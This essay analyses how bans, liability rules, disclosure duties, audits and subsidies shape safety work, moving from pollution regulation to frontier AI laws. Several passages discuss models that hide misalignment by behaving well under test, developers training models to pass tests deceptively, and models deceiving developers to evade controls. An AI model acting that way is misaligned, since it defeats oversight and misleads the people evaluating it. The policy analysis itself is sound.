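| 90% | 18 | 3 |
| More than 90% | 7 | 22 |

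Most of the 16 scrubbers in the top row belonged to plants that qualified for the 70% requirement. Popp also linked the scrubbers to the patents that existed when companies installed them. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing the gas. Patents from the 1990s also lowered running costs, and each year's new patents raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points. The fixed limit had encouraged plenty of research, but nearly all of it was aimed at meeting the limit at a lower cost.

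The number of patents nevertheless fell after 1990. Companies did not have to install scrubbers, and many switched to low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper after railways were deregulated. Taylor and colleagues therefore dispute the credit economists give permit trading. They point out that the best scrubbers already removed 95% of sulphur dioxide by 1989, and that most of the improvement in cost and performance came under the older rules. The permit system also shrank the market for a cheaper type of scrubber that companies had been developing in the 1980s, when they expected a different law.

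Both accounts can be right, because Taylor and colleagues look at the best technology available while Popp looks at what power companies bought. Strict limits created the scrubber industry and produced most of its technical progress. Permits then gave companies a reason to use and refine scrubbers that performed better than the old limit required, although only 26 scrubbers in Popp's data come from the permit years.

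### When a ban can do the work

With both CFCs and sulphur dioxide, scientists knew what the harm was and could measure its cause in tons. Authorities could find violations by checking factories, trade records and smokestacks. Companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemical or equipment for complying with the law.

Companies also believed that the rules would take effect. This belief seems to matter even more than how strict the rules are. The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut, but its trade restrictions made it credible, and research grew quickly. Sulphur dioxide patents peaked in 1988, while Congress was debating a law it never passed. Companies had done the research because they expected a law. A government can't rely on this for long, since companies that invest for a law that never arrives will be slower to invest the next time.

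Bans on harmful AI can produce new safety technology in the same way if they meet these conditions. Sexual images made without consent and misalignment that a model hides are harms at opposite ends of the range.

### Sexual images made without consent

The EU's new ban on AI systems that make these images comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. A tester can ask an image generator for a forbidden picture and see whether it produces one. A developer that adds good safeguards can keep almost all its customers, because most of them want other kinds of pictures. The EU expressly left developers free to make their systems better at generating images in general. Specialist companies could also sell filters to developers, much as equipment makers sold scrubbers to power companies.

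However, a filter can't detect whether the person in an image consented. The same image may be legal with that person's consent and illegal without it, so a developer has to refuse the request in either case or find a reliable way to collect proof of consent. The developer of an open model has a further problem, because users who run it on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

The ban requires safeguards to match the state of the art, so it avoids the fixed limit that held back scrubbers. But a developer that invents a better filter may raise the standard it has to meet itself. It gains from this only if it can sell the filter or if its rivals find the new standard harder to meet.

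Companies that run "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, are the least likely to respond to a ban by inventing safety technology. CFCs were an ingredient that refrigerator makers could replace, but the harmful image is usually what a nudification app's customers are paying for, so few of these sites have a safe product to switch to. The day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is far too short to judge the ban.

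The EU has also given companies a reason to doubt its deadlines. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A company that had prepared on time had spent money early and gained little over one that had waited.

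### Hidden misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. If it also behaves well whenever it might be under test, neither the developer nor an inspector can easily tell it from a safe one. A ban on releasing misaligned models would therefore have little effect on developers' decisions, because they might not know they were breaking the law and would see little chance of being caught.

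A solution to alignment would also be hard to sell, because customers can't tell a safe model from one that is merely good at passing tests. Alignment researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like, whereas chemists in 1987 knew which family of molecules to search.

A government could ban every model above a certain level of ability until its developer showed the model was safe. Demand for powerful AI would remain, so the first developer to meet the requirement could earn a fortune. If companies believed the ban would be enforced, it could draw far more money into alignment research than the market does now.

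But someone would have to decide what counts as showing that a model is safe. Power companies aimed for exactly the 90% the law required, and the air became cleaner anyway because the gauge measured the pollution itself. A test for misalignment measures only how a model behaves during the test. Developers under a ban would look for the cheapest way to pass, which could mean training a model to hide its aims better.

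## When a ban discourages looking for danger

A developer can also respond to a ban by not testing for danger. Under many laws a company is in more trouble if it knew about a danger than if it didn't, and a test creates a record of what it knew.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do $200 million of damage. The company could find out with a $1 million test and remove any danger with a $30 million redesign. The table shows what each choice costs on average. In the second column, victims can always prove what harmed them. In the third, they have a 5% chance of proving their case if the company never tested, and a 50% chance if its files contain a test that revealed the danger.

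| Company's choice | Cost to the company if victims can always prove their case | Cost to the company if proof depends on its tests | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $20 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| Test, and redesign if dangerous | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Test, and sell regardless | $21 million | $11 million | $21 million |

If victims can always prove their case, the company tests and redesigns, which is also best for society. If victims need the company's own files to prove their case, the company saves $3 million by not testing. It would refuse even a free test, because the possible redesign costs $3 million on average, while remaining ignorant costs the company only $1 million.

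A larger penalty encourages testing only if companies that didn't know of the danger sometimes pay it too. If damages were ten times as high, not testing would cost $10 million and the company would test. But if the law punishes only companies that knew of the danger, an ignorant company's expected penalty is zero, however large the fine.

### Choosing ignorance

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts put chemical companies in this position. Someone who develops cancer decades after using a product can't win a lawsuit without research showing that the product can cause the illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do this research, since victims rarely have the money or time and the government tests few chemicals. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore generally avoid liability, which Wagner calls "immunity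 for ignorance".

A manufacturer that does test may give the people suing it the evidence they need. Some states protect companies whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed. But others don't, and the victims' lawyers can often choose where to sue. Even in a state that offers this protection, a jury might decide that the testing fell slightly short of that standard.

A 1984 study by the US National Research Council, which Wagner cites, found no toxicity information for about 80% of some 48,500 industrial chemicals. For pesticide and drug ingredients, which generally have to pass tests before sale, the shares were 38% and 25%. Manufacturers were no more likely to have tested the chemicals they made in large quantities than the rest.

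These figures fit Wagner's argument, but they would look much the same if companies didn't fear lawsuits and simply saw no profit in testing. Testing whether a chemical caused cancer or birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 in 1982, and customers mostly assumed that products were safe anyway. Her argument also applies mainly to harms that appear slowly and have many possible causes. If a product injures people immediately, they can usually prove the cause without the company's research.

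Wagner would make it easier to hold companies liable when they skip basic testing. Courts would presume that such a company's product caused a victim's illness, as long as the victim had come into contact with the product and the link was plausible. The company would then have to prove otherwise. A company that had done the basic tests would face the ordinary rules, and one whose comprehensive tests had found the product safe would be immune from suit. But after a worrying result in a basic test, a company would again have little legal reason to investigate further, because courts demand much stronger evidence before they find it liable. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner still wants liability rules that force companies to investigate what they have deliberately avoided knowing.

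Economic theory gives more reason for optimism about lawsuits. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that strict liability leads companies to look for danger exactly as much as they should. They pay for the harm they cause whether or not they knew of the risk, so they gain by discovering it in time to prevent the harm. Under negligence rules, the result depends on details such as whether courts consider a company's failure to investigate as well as its lack of care.

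Wagner objects that Shavell assumes victims can prove their case without the company's help. Both arguments hold under their own assumptions, which roughly match the table's second and third columns. Which one applies in practice therefore depends on how much outsiders can find out for themselves.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that insurance can make a cautious company prefer not to know its own risk, even when the information is free. A company that doesn't know its risk can buy cover at an average price, but if it investigates, it may find that it belongs to a group that is charged more. In the paper's model, this drawback can outweigh the benefit of choosing better precautions. Trout's proposal for compulsory AI insurance could have the same problem if insurers charged developers more for bad test results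 but not for missing ones.

### Duties to reveal test results

A law that makes companies publish everything they find can lead them to run fewer tests. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a product if it were known to be harmless. The product has an even chance of being harmless or of doing the customer $120 of harm, and the company doesn't have to pay for that harm. If nobody knows which it is, the customer expects $60 of harm and will pay $40.

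If the company has to publish its results, it can charge $100 after a good result but sells nothing after a bad one. It earns $50 on average, compared with about $40 without testing, so the test is worth $10. If it may stay silent, it can still charge about $40 after a bad result, because customers can't tell whether it is hiding something or never tested. It then earns $70 on average, so the test is worth $30. If the test costs $20 per customer, the company will run it only if it may stay silent.

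Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyze the general case in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They find that companies always test more when they may keep the results quiet than when they must disclose them, but either rule can be better for society. The extra testing produces good news that wins over customers who would otherwise have avoided a safe product, but customers never hear the bad news. In the example, the silent company's test is a waste of money because the customer buys the product whatever the result.

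In the model, the choice of rule makes no difference under strict liability, because customers know that the company will compensate them. Under negligence, the choice matters as much as it would with no liability, because companies take the care the law requires and so never have to pay.

The case for letting companies keep quiet is weaker for the worst AI risks. In the model, the person hurt is the customer, and news that a product is safe helps the customer decide what to buy. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack made no such decision and gains little from learning that some other AI system is safe. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. In practice, regulators know too little to do that. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound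 rider, but not for a heavier one.

### No data, no market

Congress built a similar problem into the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a chemical, it had to show that existing data were inadequate. It also had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment would be exposed to a lot of it. The agency often could not make this case without the information the test would have produced.

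Companies had to hand over any safety studies they already had, but in most cases they did not have to conduct new ones. Only about 17% of their notices for new chemicals contained anything on long-term safety, according to Wagner. A company that reported a worrying result could expect demands for more tests or restrictions on sales, while one with nothing to report usually faced no follow-up.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the EPA had received complete test data for six chemicals by 1989. By 2009, the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews, and it had restricted five. One of the five was asbestos, but a court threw out most of its asbestos ban in 1991 because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail.

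In 2006 the European Union shifted the burden to companies with a regulation called REACH. A company that makes or imports at least a ton of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and larger volumes require more data. The company cannot sell the chemical without the data, so it will pay for a test that it would have refused under the American law. By the final deadline for existing chemicals in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

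Much of this information was poor. When the EU's chemicals agency checked registrations in detail, it found important gaps in most of them. A company that wants only to keep selling has a reason to submit the least the agency will accept. Manufacturers also complain about the cost, and animal welfare groups object to the number of animals used in the tests.

The United States changed its own law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests when it needs information for a review, without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must reach a decision on the safety of each new chemical before it goes on sale. But the agency still has to ask for most of the data, and its reviews are slow. In March 2024, nearly eight years after the reform, it issued the first ban under the new review process, on chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. Environmental groups criticise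 such delays, and manufacturers complain that new chemicals wait too long for approval.

### The landowners and the woodpecker

The clearest measurements of people avoiding a law in this way come from forestry. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from damaging the habitat of a protected animal living on their land. Until the animal arrives, they may do as they like with the trees.

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in pines that are usually more than 70 years old. In the 1980s a landowner with one colony had to preserve at least 60 acres of forest, and often much more, losing roughly $30,000 to $200,000 in timber sales. An owner with maturing pines and woodpeckers nearby therefore had a good reason to cut the trees early.

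*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) reports that some landowners destroyed habitat preemptively. The study followed more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 and compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few or none. Owners close to the birds were more likely to cut their trees and cut them younger. For a 50-year-old stand, the estimated chance of harvest was 51% near many colonies and 44% near none.

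In the Sandhills, the state's main woodpecker region, this early cutting removed enough forest to house between 21 and 67 colonies under ideal conditions. Only 84 colonies had been living on private land there in the early 1980s. The law also saved some forest by stopping owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and Lueck and Michael could not tell which effect was larger. The result does not apply to every species, since some habitats are harder to destroy. But *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that owners developed land about a year sooner to get ahead of habitat rules.

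In 1995 the government began offering North Carolina landowners "safe harbor" agreements, under which they no longer lose anything by letting their forests grow old. An official counts the woodpeckers on the property, and the owner promises to maintain habitat for that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may later remove the additional nesting trees after giving officials 60 days' notice so they can try to move the birds.

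A follow-up working paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), found little sign of early cutting between 1993 and 1997. The agreements may have helped, but the government had also halved the amount of forest an owner had to preserve for each colony. The two periods are also not strictly comparable, because the later data came from a survey that left out timber companies.

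Owners have a reason to sign such agreements only while the ban still applies. News From The States reports a warning that the woodpecker programme could become useless if the federal government stopped treating habitat destruction as harm, because owners could then cut the trees without an agreement.

### What a developer's own tests can be used for

AI developers' test results can also become evidence against them. In an American lawsuit, the people suing can usually obtain the defendant's internal documents. Suppose a developer found that its chatbot encouraged self-harm in 2% of test conversations, and released it anyway. A bereaved family could use the test report to show that the developer knew of the danger. That evidence may also persuade a jury to award extra damages as punishment.

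Some rules depend on what a developer could have foreseen, so ignorance is only a partial defence. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent, for instance, covers image generators that produce them as a foreseeable and reproducible result. A developer that never tested for such images could still break this rule, but the violation would be easiest to prove if the developer had run a test that produced them.

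Test results can also trigger expensive duties. Several leading developers have promised to add safeguards or delay a release if tests show that a model can help with, say, making biological weapons. The promise gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to choose a weak test or run it late.

Developers still test their models a good deal and publish many unflattering results, so fear of creating evidence is clearly not the only influence on what they do. Outsiders can also learn more about a chatbot than about an industrial chemical, because anyone can question a public model and a victim's chat history may record what it wrote. Staying ignorant therefore gives a developer less protection against claims about everyday chatbot harms. Developers are more tempted to stay ignorant of dangers that outsiders can't easily examine, such as the behaviour of models used only internally.

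### Protection for those who look

Texas has tried to avoid penalising companies for finding their own violations. Under TRAIGA, its AI act, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The defence also covers violations that a company learns of from other people's feedback or by following state guidelines. It covers those found through an internal review only if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework.

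The defence makes sense in a law that punishes intent. Without it, a developer that tested a system, found a banned use and carried on would have created evidence against itself, while one that never tested would face little risk. But the defence covers only claims under TRAIGA. The same test report could still be used as evidence in a private lawsuit or another state's case.

Other proposals protect outside testers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts for breaking the terms of use. Such a promise would help expose dangers that a developer preferred not to look for, but only in models that outsiders can access.

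The main objection to protecting a company's own tests is that it can shelter negligence. Suppose courts could no longer use the test results in the example at the start of this section. Victims would again have a 5% chance of proving their case, so a company that found the danger and sold the product regardless would expect to pay $2 million instead of $11 million. Testing and redesigning the product would cost more, at $4 million. TRAIGA's defence is open to this objection because its wording does not expressly require a company to fix what it finds. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, protected only companies that discovered a violation and cured it.

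The EPA's policy on self-reported pollution has stricter conditions. A company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation voluntarily, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. It may still have to pay back what it gained from the violation, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. An AI regulator could offer similar terms to developers that find dangerous behaviour in their own models, while leaving victims free to claim damages.

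Even well-designed protection may not be enough to get a company to test. The company in the example would still save $3 million by skipping the test, because testing may lead to a costly redesign. It would test and redesign if skipping the test carried an expected penalty of more than $3 million, or if courts adopted Wagner's presumption and made it pay for harm it had never investigated.

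## Ordering the work: duties to test, publish and be audited

A government that wants a company to run a test can order one. The company that saved $3 million by not testing would then probably also redesign a dangerous product, because a test that revealed the danger would help victims sue.

But the company could obey the order by running a test too weak to find anything, leaving victims' cases as hard to prove as before. For a mandate to work, the regulator has to be able to specify what the company must do, check whether it did it, and judge how well.

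Suppose a law orders developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could comply by asking its model ten blunt questions and reporting ten refusals. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify how hard testers must try to get around the model's safeguards and what expertise they need, since a biologist will notice useful answers that an engineer would miss. The regulator would also have to revise these instructions as models changed.

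An order to test, publish or be audited is a duty about process, because the developer must take certain steps whatever those steps reveal. A duty about results sets a level of safety and lets the developer decide how to reach it. For example, a law could require that expert testers fail to get dangerous help from a model in 99% of their attempts. Duties about results give developers more room to invent new methods, but they need a reliable measure of safety. The rule for coal plants had one, but there is none for hidden misalignment. Duties about process are easier to check, though a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

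### Why research is hard to order

Research is harder to order than testing, because nobody can describe a discovery in advance. A regulator could order a developer to find a way to detect hidden misalignment. If the developer reported two years later that it had failed, the regulator couldn't easily tell bad luck from lack of effort.

The regulator could instead require effort, such as a fixed share of compute for safety research, but this would give the developer a reason to relabel its ordinary work as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes products both better and safer, so a developer could count all of it as safety research or none. OpenAI set its own 20% compute target for Superalignment but, according to one of Kahn's sources, never settled how to count it.

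Suppose a law ordered the $10 million study that brings the developer $4 million in benefits. Doing it properly would cost the developer a net $6 million, while handing in a superficial report with no benefits would cost only $1 million. The developer would therefore do the real study only if it expected a penalty of more than $5 million for the superficial one. If the maximum fine were $1 million, it would hand in the superficial report even if it were certain to be caught.

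Regulators do better when they can describe the study they want. Drug regulators can specify a trial down to the number of patients, though they still often wait years for the studies they order.

### The main AI mandates

Three American states and the European Union have passed mandates for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are part of its AI Act but separate from the bans in Article 5. The table shows the status of all four in December 2026.

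| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same | Main safety duties generally start at 10²⁵ calculations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any company that offers such a model in the EU |
| Main safety duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Broadly the same | Broadly the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce serious risks; protect the model from theft |
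| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

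A safety framework is a developer's published plan for dealing with catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists what a framework must cover under Illinois law, including how the developer will recognise that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it will then apply, and how it will manage models it uses only internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

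The duty to report incidents is narrow. In Illinois, developers must report the theft of a model, or loss of control over it, only if someone is hurt or killed. They must also report catastrophic harm. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, they must report it only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cyberattack by AI agents that injured nobody, such as the one on Hugging Face, might therefore not count.

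New York's regulators have more room to fill such gaps. They can write detailed rules themselves, while California's law relies on recommendations to the legislature for updating its definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). This power matters because a sensible test may be out of date within a year.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes the work in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

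Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models and, with some exceptions, have independent experts test it. They also agree to look for unexpected behaviour through open-ended testing. This commitment is the closest any of the four comes to ordering research. A developer has to investigate its own model, but it doesn't have to look for new safety methods or share what it learns with rivals.

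The state laws are mostly about disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York as requiring developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. The developer decides in its own framework which assessments to make. SB 53 also provides for planning a public computing cluster that researchers could use, but that would fund research rather than require it.

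These modest requirements probably helped the laws pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. A careful developer may therefore have to do little extra work. The laws still make it harder for that developer to quietly drop its safety work when money is short, and they force less careful rivals to publish something.

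### A duty to keep your own promises

A large developer can break these state laws by failing to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that promises six months of tests for every model breaks the law if it stops after four months, but one that promises "appropriate testing" can stop after four weeks and argue that this was appropriate.

Anthropic keeps a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the new framework weaker and complains that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53. A company has good reason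 to limit its legally binding promises, though the dispute doesn't prove that the law made Anthropic promise less.

Developers can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may well be improvements, since the first thresholds in a young field are largely guesses. Illinois will require developers to publish and justify important changes within 30 days, so outsiders will at least be able to object.

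The fines add little pressure. $1 million pays for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, at the rate Josh You estimates. Bad publicity or a charge of misleading the public may worry an American developer more than the fine. EU fines can be much larger, up to €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

### Whether companies comply

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether developers comply with it. An older and much smaller mandate gives some idea of what can go wrong. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish the results.

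Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. The investigators found 18 audits, and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer with no audit might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it didn't need one.

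The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Frontier developers can't hide so easily, because a regulator can list the companies with over $500 million in revenue and models of the required size. Anyone can check whether those companies have published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether they follow it. The laws in California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, which should help expose companies that don't.

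### What a published report can settle

A developer can publish a long, serious report and still leave outsiders unsure how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's August report, for example, breaks the case for low misalignment risk into eight claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect any higher risk.

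If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, the conclusion that they are safe will stop holding as models become more capable, whether or not Anthropic publishes another report in the same form.

Anthropic also left some examples out of the published version of the report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

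METR had much more access when it examined a different part of the same report, on the danger that AI could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the report understated how much AI was speeding up research, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with this access, METR found that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

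Outside review can improve these documents. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. But the original report would have satisfied a law that required only publication.

### What auditors can check

Illinois will go further starting in 2028, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Developers may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

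The developer will still choose and pay the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested how much this matters for pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who typically reported pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois could copy this arrangement, although few people are qualified to audit frontier models.

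An audit may also be too narrow, even if the auditor is honest. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, and could truthfully report that the developer ran every test it promised even if METR would doubt that those tests could detect the danger.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says much of the talk about auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop good safety standards while they have to rely on developers' private judgement.

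Probably the best argument for disclosure mandates is that published evidence about current models could help regulators write future duties about results, even if it can't yet show that a model is safe. How well this works depends on what developers leave out. Illinois, for instance, lets them redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their reports on new models, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

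### Whom to regulate

Many AI products involve two companies, a developer that trains a general model and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. A minimum safety standard can apply to either company or both. Two economic models predict different effects if a weak standard applies only to the specialist.

In the first, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the developer invests in a model's performance and safety, the specialist adds to both, and they share the revenue. In the paper's simplest example, converted to dollars, each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. A company pays $1 million to add 10 points, $6.25 million to add 25 and $16 million to add 40.

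| Rule | Points added by developer | Points added by specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Developer must add 30 and finished product must reach 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | $21 million | $21 million |

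A standard of 40 points can make the product less safe, even though the product already has 50 points without it. The standard lets the developer stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to supply all 40 points. Without the standard, the developer wouldn't risk this, because the specialist would still add only 25 points and the developer's profit would fall to $12.5 million.

In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Neither would add 30 points voluntarily, because it would pay the whole cost of the extra points and collect only half the revenue from them. If a rule requires both to add the points, each company can be sure that the other will too.

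Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always a weak standard for specialists that backfires when costs rise in this way and both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway. In simulations, the problem remained when the companies could bargain over how to split the revenue. It never arises in their model if the standard applies only to the developer, or is higher than the level of safety the companies would have reached without it.

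*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such effect. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing firms, which pay the cost when the AI makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. Each firm can make the AI safer by buying more training data. Each unit costs the same but prevents fewer mistakes than the one before, so a firm stops buying when the next unit isn't worth its price.

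The firm therefore aims for a fixed total. It invests:

max(0, *k* − *s*)

Here *k* is the firm's target and *s* is the safety it gets from the developer. If the target is 50 and the developer supplies 20, the firm adds 30. If the developer supplies nothing, the firm adds 50. A legal minimum of 40 changes nothing, because the firm would have brought the total to 50 anyway. A minimum above 50 raises total safety.

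In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the specialist instead adds a fixed amount:

(share of revenue × revenue per point) ÷ (2 × *c*)

Adding *x* points costs *c* × *x*². With a half share, $1 million per point and a *c* of $10,000, the specialist adds 25 points. The developer's contribution doesn't affect this number, so only a legal minimum can make the specialist fill a gap that the developer leaves.

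Tsoy attributes the different results to the earlier model's cost assumptions and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The cost assumptions seem to matter most, since Laufer and colleagues still found backfiring when they allowed bargaining, and competition in Tsoy's model affects the size of a firm's target but not whether it has one. Tsoy's assumption suits safety work that a firm can buy by the unit, such as more training examples. The earlier model's assumption suits work that depends on a small team at the specialist, whose members become overstretched as they take on more.

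The danger of backfiring applies mainly to rules for companies that adapt AI models, such as hospitals' suppliers, but the four mandates in the earlier table mostly regulate the developers of the models themselves. We can learn little about catastrophes from either economic model. Tsoy leaves them out, and in the model by Laufer and colleagues, customers pay for every improvement in safety, though in practice they rarely pay to protect strangers.

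Tsoy also examines audits that force the developer to reach a minimum level of safety. These never lower total safety, but they may not raise it either. If an audit makes the developer supply 35 points instead of 20, a firm with a target of 50 cuts its own contribution from 30 to 15. This can still save money, because the developer does the work once instead of each firm doing it separately. Total safety rises only when the developer supplies more than the firms' target, and a very strict standard may drive the developer out of the market. These results assume that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and impose fines large enough to make everyone obey. American states with a $1 million fine and no settled test for misalignment are far from meeting those conditions.

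Higher fines for accidents increase total safety in Tsoy's model, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies can raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. Who should receive the subsidy depends on whether the firms still invest in safety. If they do, subsidizing them raises the level of safety they aim for, whereas subsidizing the developer may only replace money the firms would have spent. If the developer supplies so much safety that the firms have stopped investing, only a subsidy to the developer makes the product safer.

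## Paying for the work: grants and tax credits

The developer loses $6 million by doing the $10 million study. A government could remove this financial reason to skip the study by paying the developer $6 million to do it or fining it $6 million for not doing it. The incentive is the same because either policy makes doing the study $6 million more attractive relative to skipping it.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, show that this still holds when the authority checks only some companies and gets some cases wrong. Say the work costs a company *e*, and the authority checks it with probability *p*. When it checks, it wrongly rejects real work with probability *a* and wrongly accepts missing work with probability *b*. The payment or fine then has to be at least:

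*e* ÷ (*p* × (1 − *a* − *b*))

If the authority checks everyone and makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time, it must offer $7.5 million to get the study done. At 30% it must offer $15 million. At 50% its judgments are no better than chance, and no sum gives the developer a reason to do the real study. Switching from fines to payments therefore doesn't solve the problem of an authority that can't judge safety research.

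The government has to pay a reward every time a company complies, but it collects a fine only when a company doesn't. If 20 developers obey an order because they fear a fine, the government spends money only on checking that they complied. Paying each of them $6 million would cost it $120 million, and it would have to pay again for the next study.

Payments have the advantage of working even on judgment-proof companies. A start-up that could pay only part of a $6 million fine would still gain all of a $6 million payment.

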